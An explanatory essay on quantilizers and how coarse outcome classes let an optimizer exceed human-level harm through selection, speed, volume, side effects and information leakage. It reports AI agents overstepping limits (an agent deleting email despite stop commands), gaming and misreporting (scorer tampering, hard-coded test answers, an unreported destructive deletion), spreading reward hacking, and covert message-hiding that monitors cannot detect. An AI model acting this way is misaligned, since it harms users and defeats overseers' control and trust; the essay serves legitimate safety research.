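### Divergence over classes and within them

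A designer might measure the KL divergence between the quantilizer and its base distribution to detect such departures, but the result depends on whether the measurement covers actions or only outcome classes.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) groups the outputs of language model agents by what they make the surrounding software do. A JSON object and a function call written as text may issue the same database query, in which case they count as one action and their probabilities are added. The penalty for departing from a reference policy then applies to these grouped actions. This grouping is fine-grained because the software runs the same operation with the same arguments either way, so any hidden harm probably depends little on the format. Hidden harm could vary much more within a class that contains every mailing from 1 to 10,000.

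The KL chain rule separates the two levels. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, state it for pairs of variables: compare the first variable, then compare the second given the first. Here the first variable is the class and the second is the action. Let $\bar Q(d)$ and $\bar p_M(d)=\bar p(d)/\rho$ be the probabilities of class $d$ under the quantilizer and its base distribution. Let $Q_d$ and $w_d$ be the corresponding distributions of actions within that class. Then

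$$D(Q\,\|\,p_M)=D(\bar Q\,\|\,\bar p_M)+\sum_d\bar Q(d)\,D(Q_d\,\|\,w_d).$$

The formula follows from writing each action's probability as the probability of its class times its probability within the class. The ratio $Q(m)/p_M(m)$ is then a product of two ratios, so its logarithm is a sum, and averaging over the quantilizer's actions gives the formula. Since KL divergence is never negative, the divergence for classes cannot exceed the divergence for actions.

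The next table applies the formula to the mailing example at $q=0.1$, with divergences in bits (base-2 logarithms).

| Classes and method | Over classes | Within classes | Total | Average emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts, either method | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 | 20 |
| Bands, quantilize over actions | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 | 54.5 |
| Bands, take the best member | 3.32 | 6.49 | 9.81 | 99 |
| Single class, quantilize over actions | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 9,500.5 |
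| Single class, take the best member | 0 | 13.29 | 13.29 | 10,000 |

With a single class, the divergence over classes is zero under both methods, so a designer who looked only at that column would conclude that the machine was imitating people perfectly, even though it was sending thousands of times as many emails.

The total is more informative, but it is 3.32 bits both for the quantilizer that sends 20 emails and for the one that sends about 9,500. Both totals measure departure from $p_M$, and under the coarse record $p_M$ is itself far from what people do. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that trusted people never take a certain action, but an imperfect imitation of them and the agent both take it with the same tiny probability. The agent's divergence from the imitation is then zero and the people's divergence from the imitation is tiny, but the agent's divergence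 from the people is infinite. In the mailing example, people never send 54 emails, but the quantilizer that uses bands sometimes does, so its divergence from the human distribution of counts is also infinite.

At the level of classes, a finite comparison with people is possible. The quantilizer uses only reachable classes, so replacing $\bar p_M$ with the human class probabilities $\bar p$ adds exactly $\log_2(1/\rho)$:

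$$D(\bar Q\,\|\,\bar p)=D(\bar Q\,\|\,\bar p_M)+\log_2\frac1\rho\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{q\rho}.$$

This is the logarithm of the limit on harm with $k$ left out. Divergence over classes depends only on how often each class occurs, so it can't account for $k$, which depends on how costs differ among the members of a class.

Estimating the human probabilities can add another error. If the estimate for some class is up to $\lambda$ times too high, and $\rho$ is computed from the same estimates, the limit on harm also rises by a factor of up to $\lambda$. Carey notes that quantilizers trained on demonstrations have only a sample from the base distribution and only approximate the ideal quantilizer, and that either error may compromise the guarantee. The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator doesn't know enough in these situations to rule out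 things people would never do, so it has to give them some probability. For a class of such things, $\lambda$ is infinite because the true human probability is zero.

A language model's estimates can also change with the layout of its input. Mu and colleagues trained a small model on simulated web tasks, then reversed the order of the input fields without changing their contents. The model's most probable action changed in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. A designer who uses a language model to estimate class probabilities should therefore check them with the input format that the machine will use.

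A small total divergence from a trustworthy distribution doesn't guarantee that expected harm is small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, another distribution can diverge from that one arbitrarily little and still have an arbitrarily large average. They were studying errors in learned reward functions, but the theorem applies equally to hidden harm within a class.

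Suppose an action does a million units of harm and has a base probability of one in a trillion. Raising this to one in ten thousand adds 100 units to the expected harm, while the divergence is only about 0.0025 bits. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise the action's probability to at most one in a hundred billion, which adds about 0.00001 units. With light tails, a small divergence keeps the average close to the original. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, but this is only weak reassurance about hidden harms, which nobody has measured.

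### How much selection a class leaves open

A quantilizer performs about as well as an optimizer whose output is limited to $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, plus a small constant. At $q=0.1$, this limit is the same 3.32 bits. In a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, about one draw in ten falls in the top tenth, so the first such draw takes ten draws on average. An optimizer that could output only a number from this list would need about $\log_2 10$ bits, or 3.32, to point to it. If the list is random and no action straddles the cutoff, the first draw in the top fraction has exactly the quantilizer's distribution.

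Picking the best of $N$ equally weighted members of a class takes $\log_2 N$ bits of selection. This is 6.5 bits for the 90 counts in the band 10–99, and 13.3 for the single class of 10,000. Any class with more than ten such members therefore allows more selection than $q=0.1$ does. Such classes are easy to create by accident. An email with 20 places where either of two synonyms would do has about a million wordings, and a record that treats them all as equivalent leaves 20 bits of choice within one class.

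When the quantilizer works on actions, its 3.32 bits cover all selection, both between classes and within them. If it instead works on classes and then takes the best action in the chosen class, the selection within the class adds to the 3.32 bits. With classes of 10,000 actions, the total can reach 16.6 bits, as much as quantilizing over actions at $q=0.00001$.

The number of members in a class limits how much selection a method can apply within it, though the method may apply less. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a common formula gives the divergence from the base model as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is known to be too high in some cases. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the formula grows without limit while the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or one bit. This happens with two equally likely answers, because more draws make the better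 one almost certain but can't find a third. A class with two equally likely members therefore allows at most one bit of selection, however long the machine searches.

A designer who wants some optimization within classes can limit it the same way as selection between them. The machine draws a class, keeps only the best-scoring fraction $s$ of its members, measured by the within-class rule, and draws one of those. No action's probability can then exceed $p_M(m)/(qs)$, and the limit on harm becomes $k/(qs\rho)$ times the human level. Keeping the better half adds one bit of selection and doubles the limit. Keeping only the best 1 in 10,000 multiplies the limit by 10,000. In the single-class mailing example, that raises it to about 500 million emails, far more than the 10,000 the machine can send.

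## Coarse classes that ignore speed and number

Suppose the office treats each email as a separate action, rather than treating a whole day's emails as one action, as the day's-mailing calculation did. The outcome record lists the recipient, the kind of message and whether it arrived. Office workers send invitations, reminders and replies to suppliers all the time, so a machine's emails of these kinds are matched actions. But the record leaves out how many emails the machine has already sent, and how quickly. A machine that sends 10,000 invitations in a day therefore takes 10,000 matched actions, even though no office worker has ever sent close to that many in a day.

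### From one email to a day's worth

A designer might argue that this is still safe, because a person could have sent any one of the emails:

1. With each email, the quantilizer does at most $1/q$ times as much expected harm as a person does with one email.
2. The harm of a day's emails is the sum of the harms of the separate emails.
3. Therefore the quantilizer does at most $1/q$ times as much expected harm in a day as a person does.

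Taylor's theorem gives the limit in step 1 if the machine can bring about every human class and its emails do no more harm on average than people's emails in the same class. But the conclusion also requires that the machine send no more emails than the person, a premise the argument leaves out.

Let $\bar c$ be the average hidden cost of a human email. If a person sends 50 emails a day, the machine sends 10,000 and $q=0.1$, then

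$$\frac{\text{machine's daily cost}}{\text{person's daily cost}}\;\le\;\frac{10{,}000\times\bar c/0.1}{50\times\bar c}=2{,}000.$$

The quantilizer can reach this limit. Suppose that one human email in ten is an unsolicited invitation that wastes a minute of the recipient's time, and the other nine waste none. A person then wastes five minutes of other people's time a day. If invitations score highest, the 0.1-quantilizer sends only invitations, and its 10,000 emails waste 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours.

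The factor of 2,000 is the product of 10 from selection by score and 200 from the number of emails. Raising $q$ reduces only the factor of 10. A machine with $q=1$ copies the human mixture of emails exactly but still does 200 times as much harm per day as the human. To reduce the harm to ten times the human level, the designer would have to limit the machine to 50 emails a day at $q=0.1$, or to 500 at $q=1$.

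### Harms that do not add up

Even the figure of 2,000 depends on step 2, and some harms of bulk email don't add up in this way. *The Criminal Spam Act of 2003* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2003) described spammers who relayed their mail through other people's servers, some of which shut down completely under tens of thousands of undeliverable messages. If a server fails at 5,000 messages a day, a person who sends 50 never causes a failure, and a machine that sends 10,000 causes one every day. The person's expected cost from failures is zero, so no multiple of it is as large as the machine's.

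A designer can't use a cost function $c(a)$, evaluated on one email at a time, to assign each message its share of the failure, because that share depends on the other messages sent that day. It is zero on a day with 50 messages and positive on a day with 10,000.

Other harms depend on which actions occur together, and these can escape the limit even when the machine sends no more emails than a person. Suppose five routine messages, sent in a certain order, would persuade a bank clerk to pay an invoice into the wrong account. An office worker would send each message at the right point with probability 0.1, and so would send all five once in 100,000 tries. If each message also scores highest when its turn comes, a 0.1-quantilizer that draws separately for each email sends all five every time.

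As in the earlier example of ten draws at $q=0.5$, the limits for the separate draws multiply:

$$\frac{Q(a_1,\dots,a_n)}{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})}{p(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})}\;\le\;\left(\frac1q\right)^{n}.$$

For five emails at $q=0.1$, this is 100,000, which the bank example reaches. A quantilizer that drew once for the whole sequence could raise the sequence's probability only to one in 10,000.

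How much of this freedom a quantilizer uses depends on its utility function. If the utility of an email covers only its immediate result, all five messages will rank at the top only by coincidence. If it covers everything the email eventually leads to, including a payment, the early messages can score well because of the later ones. The quantilizer is then close to an ordinary planner that uses human-sized steps.

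### Taylor's warning about repeated games

Repeated games, which MIRI listed among quantilizers' weak points, raise the same problem. In Taylor's two-round example, the player names a number between 0 and 1 in each round and gains that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with $q=0.125$ can treat the pair of numbers as one action and draw uniformly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Or it can quantilize each round separately, so that both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1.

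Suppose all the hidden cost comes from pairs with both numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 games. The table compares the two methods and a third, in which the designer relaxes the separate draws until they carry the same risk as the joint draw.

| Method | Average gain | Cost relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for the pair, $q=0.125$ | 1.67 | 8 |
| A draw for each round, $q=0.125$ | 1.88 | 64 |
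| A draw for each round, $q=0.354$ | 1.65 | 8 |

Separate draws at $q=0.125$ earn more than the joint draw, but only by exceeding the limit of 8 that $q=0.125$ normally provides. With the same limit on cost, they earn slightly less.

The relaxation grows with the number of draws. To keep the ratio for a whole sequence of $n$ actions below 10, each draw needs $q=0.1^{1/n}$. For 50 emails this is about 0.955, so the machine may discard the lowest-scoring 4.5% of human choices at each step. For 10,000 emails it may discard only about one choice in 4,300 and gains almost nothing over plain imitation. Even then, the ratio compares the machine with an imaginary person who also sends 10,000 emails, so it doesn't limit the harm that comes from the number of emails alone.

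Taylor also considered assuming that costs add up across rounds. Under that assumption, separate draws are acceptable, because the total cost is at most $1/q$ times the cost of the same number of draws from the base distribution. Taylor then gave an example that casts doubt on the assumption. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution makes either choice equally likely. Elsewhere, a computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spelled out the code of a hostile AI, the base distribution would still make each individual trade half the time, so an additive calculation would put the AI's cost at no more than twice that of trading at random.

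Taylor didn't think that independent quantilization would produce this result. The example is contrived, and nothing in each minute's profits would favour the hostile program. It is meant to show that an additive limit can allow behaviour whose harm comes entirely from the pattern. In the office, the concern is with more ordinary patterns, such as a series of emails that together pressure somebody into a decision.

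### Larger units in practice

Drawing once for a whole task avoids the repeated factor of $1/q$. Carey tested this approach on three simulated tasks, ranking recordings of complete episodes by a flawed score and training an imitator on the highest-ranked ones. In all three tasks, the resulting quantilizers did better on the true score than a program that optimized the flawed one.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. With a simulated hopping robot, the flawed score rewarded leaning forward, and the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ substantially outperformed the imitator. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator on a car-driving task and a pinball game, even though the pinball game was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Carey had 3,835 recordings for the robot, the top hundredth of which is about 38, and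 only 380 for the pinball game. An office that treated each working day as one action would need several years of records from one worker, or records from many workers, to collect as many examples.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a method that keeps small actions but limits their combined effect. It applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and each action sets the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy calls the resulting policy quantilal.

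Let $\sigma$ be the human policy and $\pi$ the machine's. Let $Z_\sigma(s)$ and $Z_\pi(s)$ be the shares of time each spends in state $s$, with later moments counting for less if the designer discounts the future. In each state the machine receives a known reward $R(s)$ and incurs an unknown penalty $P(s)\ge0$. The designer assumes only that the average penalty under the human policy is at most 1, and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value of reward minus $\eta$ times penalty, where $\eta$ sets how much weight the penalty gets.

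The worst penalty for the machine falls entirely on the state that it visits most often relative to people. In that state the penalty can be as high as $1/Z_\sigma(s)$ without breaking the assumption about people, and the machine then pays $Z_\pi(s)/Z_\sigma(s)$ on average. The best policy is therefore the one that maximizes

$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s)\;-\;\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}.$$

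If people never visit some state, the ratio there is infinite and the machine must avoid it altogether.

The formula has no power of $n$ because it limits visits over the whole run rather than each choice separately. Kosoy also proved that finding a quantilal policy isn't much harder than ordinary planning. With the usual geometric discounting, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Unlike an optimal policy, it may need to choose at random.

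These results assume a finite number of states and a designer who knows how every action changes them. They also assume that the unknown penalty depends on the current state and adds up over time in the same way as the reward. So the method replaces the assumption that harm adds up across actions with one that it adds up across states. Whether this is an improvement for the office depends on what the states contain.

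Suppose each step of the process is one email and the state is the kind of email just sent. A machine that sends the same mix of emails as a person has a ratio of exactly 1 in every state, whether it sends 50 emails a day or 10,000, because $Z$ records only proportions. If each step is instead one second of an eight-hour day, a person spends 50 of the 28,800 seconds in the state "sending" and the machine spends 10,000. The ratio is then 200, which counts against the machine. If the state also includes a running total of the day's emails, and no person ever sends more than 50, the ratio becomes infinite at the 51st email.

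Adding the full history to the state would also deal with the five messages to the bank clerk, since the harmful sequence would then be a single state with its own penalty. But with ten kinds of email, a day of 50 emails has $10^{50}$ possible histories, and nobody could estimate how often people visit each one. Under quantilal control, the designer therefore still chooses an outcome record when deciding what a state is and how long a step lasts.

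### The same result, sooner

Speed and number can vary separately. A machine could send 10,000 emails over a year at a human pace, or do a single week-long job in a second. The fast job's final result may be identical to the human one, but other people lose the time in which they could have objected, corrected a mistake or stopped the work.

A machine's speed changes the harm within an outcome class even if the machine plans exactly as well as people do. Suppose the class is "someone has cleared out the shared archive", and workers start 1,000 clear-outs, 100 of which are mistakes because a colleague still needs the files. Each clear-out takes a week, during which colleagues notice and stop 90 of the 100 mistakes. The class then contains 910 completed clear-outs, of which 10, or about 1.1%, are mistakes. A machine that starts the same 1,000 but finishes each in a second completes them all,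 so 10% are mistakes.

So the machine's average harm in this class is 9.1 times the human average. In the formula for the limit on hidden cost, $k$ is 9.1, and at $q=0.1$ the limit is 91 times the human level instead of 10 times. Much of the safety of human clear-outs came from the people watching, who don't appear in a record of final results. A designer who looked only at completed clear-outs would see a very low rate of human mistakes and might wrongly conclude that the class was safe.

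In February 2026, an AI agent took an ordinary office action, deleting email, faster than its user could intervene. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, it began deleting messages and continued despite repeated commands to stop, which Yue sent from her phone. She ran to the computer hosting the agent. In screenshots published in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she complains to the agent that she couldn't stop it until she killed every process on the machine. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, put the loss at more than 200 emails.

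OpenClaw isn't a quantilizer, and the account comes from Yue's own posts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that her large inbox triggered context compaction, in which a long-running agent compresses its earlier material to make room for more. The instruction to ask first apparently disappeared in the process. Speed didn't start the deletions, but it did affect how much she lost. If it takes two minutes to reach the computer, an agent that deletes an email every ten seconds will have removed 12, and one that deletes two a second will have removed 240.

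Deleting is among the most common things people do with an email, so each of the agent's steps would have matched a record of single deletions. The number of emails also mattered. The agent had worked well enough on a small "toy" inbox that Yue came to trust it, and it failed only on her real inbox, which held many more emails.

### AlphaStar's action limits

DeepMind ran into both problems, in a harmless setting, when it built AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Players control many units at once in real time, so a program that issues orders fast enough can win battles without a better plan. Earlier StarCraft programs issued thousands or tens of thousands of actions a minute.

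DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players by predicting the actions in recorded games, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The second stage also penalized it for departing from the human-like policy it had learned in the first. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the final version penalized the KL divergence from that policy. The penalty was meant to keep the program exploring a variety of human strategies, not to make it safe.

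An early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. DeepMind reported in *AlphaStar* (2019), its announcement of the matches, that the program averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted after an average delay of 350 milliseconds. The company concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions, not faster clicking.

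DeepMind had also capped AlphaStar's actions at 50 in any 5 seconds, 100 in 15 seconds, 160 in 30 seconds and 300 in a minute, basing these limits on human statistics. Players who watched the games objected that this allowed superhuman bursts, because a program could stay idle for four seconds and then use all 50 actions in the fifth, a rate of 3,000 a minute. They pointed to a battle in which AlphaStar had directed groups of units on three fronts at once, with a precision they thought no human could match.

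Five days after its announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's average was high partly because of rapid-fire hot-keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes exceeded those of both players. People who play StarCraft make hundreds of actions a minute, but not hundreds of useful ones, because they often repeat a command several times when once would do. The original comparison was too coarse because an action count puts these redundant clicks in the same class as well-aimed orders to separate units.

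DeepMind tightened the limits for the version that reached the top league later in 2019. Vinyals and colleagues allowed it at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any 5 seconds. It viewed the game through a movable camera, as people do, whereas the early version had seen all visible units at once. It acted about 110 milliseconds after each observation and chose in advance when to make the next one, on average 370 milliseconds later. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that limits over longer periods also held down the average action rate, and that the rate never reached a level the team considered statistically too high for a good player. Even with these limits, the program outranked 99.8% of ranked human players.

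Vinyals and colleagues didn't present these limits as an exact match. They write that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for such contests, and that they developed the conditions with professional players and the game's publisher. They add that agent and human actions remain hard to compare, because a computer can precisely carry out a different action at every step. Similarity to people did restrain the program in some respects. It could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it didn't seem to exploit this, which the team attributed to its human training. To limit the rate of play, though, the designers relied on a separate layer of software that counted actions and enforced a cap.

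The limit also affected what the program learned. In a smaller experiment, reducing the permitted rate made AlphaStar much weaker, as expected. Raising it also made the program weaker, possibly because it spent its training refining its control of single units rather than developing new strategies.

### Drawing the line by count

Lawmakers faced a similar question when they tried to separate bulk email from ordinary correspondence. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* (2011), a criminal provision that Congress added in 2003 as part of the CAN-SPAM legislation, prohibits several deceptive or unauthorized ways of sending "multiple" commercial emails. It defines the word by count, with a higher set of counts for a heavier maximum sentence:

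| Period | "Multiple" means more than | Heavier sentence above |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 100 | 2,500 |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 250,000 |

The provision doesn't forbid all large mailings, so an office can honestly send 10,000 invitations from its own account without breaking it. But the definition is a useful model of an outcome record that includes number. It uses several periods for the same reason AlphaStar's limits did, since a daily limit of 100 alone would permit 36,500 emails a year.

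A sender who stays at 27 emails a day remains under all three limits indefinitely, which may be acceptable, since many people write that much. But an office worker who sends 50 commercial emails on each of 21 working days exceeds the monthly limit without doing anything unusual. Because the shortest period is 24 hours, 100 emails in a day count the same as 100 in a second. One hundred emails to one person also count the same as one email each to 100 people, though the first could be harassment. If a quantilizer's record had only the classes "up to 100" and "more than 100" emails a day, and it scored well by sending more email, it could send 100 whenever the within-class rule allowed it, twice as many as the office worker sends.

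A count also needs a rule about whose actions to add together. The Senate Judiciary Committee described "account churning", in which a spammer registers many accounts under false details and sends mail from one after another, so that email providers can't see the size of the whole mailing. The committee amended its bill to make clear that prosecutors could add up emails sent from any combination of such accounts. An office could evade a count in the same way by accident if it ran 200 copies of an agent and limited each to 50 emails a day. Each copy would send no more than a person might, but together they could send 10,000 a day.

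## Coarse classes that ignore side effects and leaked information

A record of how many actions a machine takes, and how fast, can leave out how the machine got its result. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room. A camera films whatever lies on a scale, and a person presses a button when there is food. The system could get the right readings by bringing a sandwich. It could also put a realistic printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, place a rock of the same weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button.

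If the outcome record contains only the image, the weight and the button press, the sandwich and the rock belong to the same class. People often bring sandwiches into rooms, so the class has plenty of probability under human behavior. The trick is therefore a matched action, even though hardly anyone would do it.

Adding readings helps up to a point. Taylor and colleagues suggest describing a situation by what the system would observe if it acted further. Moving the camera would show that the picture is flat, so a record that included the side view would put the picture and a real sandwich in different classes. But the system might also unplug its sensors and connect itself to a simulated world it had made, which would respond to every later test just as a real sandwich would. Later readings alone could not separate these two cases. Taylor and colleagues tentatively suggest also considering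 what the system could have observed in the past, because just before the switch it could still have checked the table and found no sandwich. They doubt that a system would go to such trouble for a sandwich, but think it more likely when the real task is very hard.

### Materials from the neighbours' houses

In another of the agenda's examples, the system achieves the intended result but causes harm elsewhere. It has to build a house for a homeless family, and it strips the materials from nearby houses. A record that describes only the new house, however detailed, could put this in the same class as building with purchased timber. The record must also cover the neighbours' houses to separate the two. The designer can't simply require that nothing else in the world change, because the family's life is supposed to improve. Nor can anyone list every possible side effect in advance, so some researchers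 look for general measures of impact.

Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values. This happens because the objective doesn't penalize changes to those other variables. For example, an optimizer that counts dollars but not roofs will strip one more roof if doing so saves ten dollars.

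A quantilizer resists this tendency for variables that the record includes. Suppose people strip a neighbour's house in one building project in a million, and the machine can match everything people do. If the record mentions neighbours' houses, a 0.1-quantilizer strips them in at most one project in 100,000. If the record leaves them out, the within-class rule sets the machine's starting rate, whatever the human rate is.

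For example, suppose the machine's only job is to build the house, and the record describes only the finished building. A house made from purchased materials does one unit of harm, in noise and dust, whether a human or the machine builds it. Stripping the neighbours' houses for materials does 500 units but scores higher because the materials are free. If the within-class rule gives stripping probability $w$, the machine's average harm is $1+499w$, which is also $k$, the ratio of machine harm to human harm within the class.

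| Within-class rule | $w$ | $k$ | Chance of stripping at $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the methods people use | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives stripping one chance in a thousand | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Splits evenly between buying and stripping | 0.5 | 250.5 | 1 |
| Splits evenly between all plans | 0.996 | 498 | 1 |

The last row assumes five timber merchants and 20 nearby houses, any three of which would supply enough material. There are 1,140 ways to choose three houses from 20, so 1,140 of the 1,145 plans involve stripping houses. An even split across the plans therefore favours whatever the machine can do in the most ways.

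Russell's argument applies only when the score rewards the neglected variable. If the utility function covered only the finished house and not its price, all the plans would score the same. Selection then couldn't favour stripping, and the chance of stripping would stay at $w$ as long as the within-class rule broke the ties. In the last row, that chance is 99.6% even without optimization.

### How often current agents cheat

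Today's AI agents give some idea of how much methods can vary when the reported result is the same, though these agents aren't quantilizers. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent had to free up space in a shared cache of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. If outcomes were classed only by free disk space, that deletion would be in the same class as deleting files nobody wanted.

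Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. The confidence intervals are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, but this uncertainty can't explain the much larger gap between the highest and lowest rates.

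A designer might use such an agent as the within-class rule, choosing an outcome and letting the agent bring it about in its usual way. If cheating scored higher and were as common in the class as in the test, quantilizing the agent's actions at $q=0.1$ could raise a cheating rate of 0.8% to 8%. With an agent that cheated 62.8% of the time, every action in the top tenth could be cheating. These figures are rough because Gray Swan's percentages are averages over very different scenarios and don't give the rate within any one outcome class.

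The rate also depends on what agents have seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An estimate of $w$ from agents working alone could therefore be badly wrong for agents that share their work.

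For programming tasks, the obvious outcome record is whether the code passes its tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code the answers to those tests or exploit flaws in them. These passes are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, as Efroni points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). Efroni's benchmark therefore plants exploits in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. In effect, the outcome record then includes whether the agent used an exploit, but only for the planted ones.

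If a designer uses an automated monitor to sort actions into classes, the classes are only as fine as the distinctions the monitor can draw, even when the log is complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor that reviews an agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

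### What the choice of a class member reveals

Members of a class can also differ in what they reveal. Call the leakage from a class the amount an observer can learn about a secret from which of its members the machine chose. Let $S$ be the secret, $M$ the chosen action and $D$ its outcome class. Measured in bits, the leakage is

$$I(S;M\mid D)=H(M\mid D)-H(M\mid D,S).$$

Here $H(M\mid D)$ is the observer's uncertainty about which member the machine will choose, given the class. $H(M\mid D,S)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer also knew the secret. If the secret does not affect the choice, the two are equal and the leakage is zero. If the secret determines the choice, $H(M\mid D,S)$ is zero, and a class of $N$ equally likely members leaks $\log_2 N$ bits.

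If an email has 1,024 equally acceptable wordings, the choice among them can carry 10 bits, since $1{,}024=2^{10}$. Over 10,000 emails, that comes to 100,000 bits, or 12,500 bytes, enough for about 2,000 words of plain text. Every email could be the kind that office workers send daily and still convey its intended message.

This is a maximum. Leakage also can't exceed the size of the secret, but some secrets take only one bit, such as whether a company is about to be sold.

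Quantilizing over the wordings themselves lowers the maximum. Suppose that the machine's base distribution $p_M$ is the same whatever the secret is, and let $Q_s$ be the quantilizer's distribution when the secret is $s$. The two can differ, because a machine that knows the secret may score the wordings differently. But no action's probability under $Q_s$ can exceed $p_M(m)/q$, so

$$I(S;M\mid D)\;\le\;I(S;M)\;\le\;\sum_s \Pr(s)\,D(Q_s\,\|\,p_M)\;\le\;\log_2\frac1q.$$

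The first inequality holds because the action determines its class, so the action carries at least as much information as the choice within the class. The second holds because $I(S;M)$ is the average KL divergence of the distributions $Q_s$ from their mean, and measuring from any other distribution can only increase it. The third is the quantilizer's usual limit on divergence.

At $q=0.1$, the machine can leak at most 3.32 bits per email instead of 10. If it makes a separate draw for each of 10,000 emails, the total can still reach about 33,200 bits, or 4,150 bytes, but a single draw for the whole mailing limits the total to 3.32 bits. If the designer quantilizes over classes and lets the machine choose the best wording, it can again leak all 10 bits per email. If separate software without access to the secret picks the wording at random, the wording leaks nothing.

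Reading the emails afterwards is a much weaker protection, and the designer has more hope of controlling how the machine chooses them. An email leaks nothing if the machine would have sent it whatever the secret was, so no single message shows whether there is a leak. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a program that makes pictures of cats and a monitor that checks whether the pictures contain messages to a third party. If only the third party can decode the messages, the monitor may have no effective way to tell which pictures contain them, even if it is more intelligent than the program.

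### Facts the sender would not have known

Most leaks in an office would need no code. Suppose a sales worker asks an assistant that can read the whole company's email to move a meeting with a supplier. The assistant writes to the supplier that Thursday is impossible because the finance director will be signing the sale of the warehouse. The sales worker didn't know about the sale and would have written only that Thursday was impossible.

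If the record lists only the recipient, the request and the tone, both emails are in one class. Thousands of harmless human emails about moving meetings then count in favour of the assistant's version. Those emails were harmless partly because their writers had no secret to mention. The assistant's version may even score better, since a supplier is more likely to agree to a request with a good reason.

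The limit of 3.32 bits doesn't apply here because it relies on the machine's base distribution being the same whatever the secret is. An assistant that draws on the whole mailbox will mention the sale only if there is one. The designer could restore the assumption by letting the assistant read only what the sales worker can read. Alternatively, the designer could include the facts an email discloses in the record, which would put the assistant's version in a class the sales worker never uses.

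With the second approach, the designer has to decide whose emails the base distribution includes. If it pools everyone in the company, it gives the disclosure some probability, because the finance director might well have written that sentence to somebody. But nobody who could properly make the disclosure was writing to this supplier. So the distribution has to describe a person in the sender's position, with the sender's knowledge.

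### Randomness over strings and over meanings

Pfau and Irving study a more general version of this problem in *Unexploitable search*. Tasks such as writing code or advising on research have many acceptable solutions, so a misaligned AI could do well by the visible standard every time while choosing among those solutions to serve another purpose. It might, for example, give sound suggestions about which experiments to run next but consistently fail to mention what the researchers have overlooked. Each omission does little harm, but the harm adds up over many requests.

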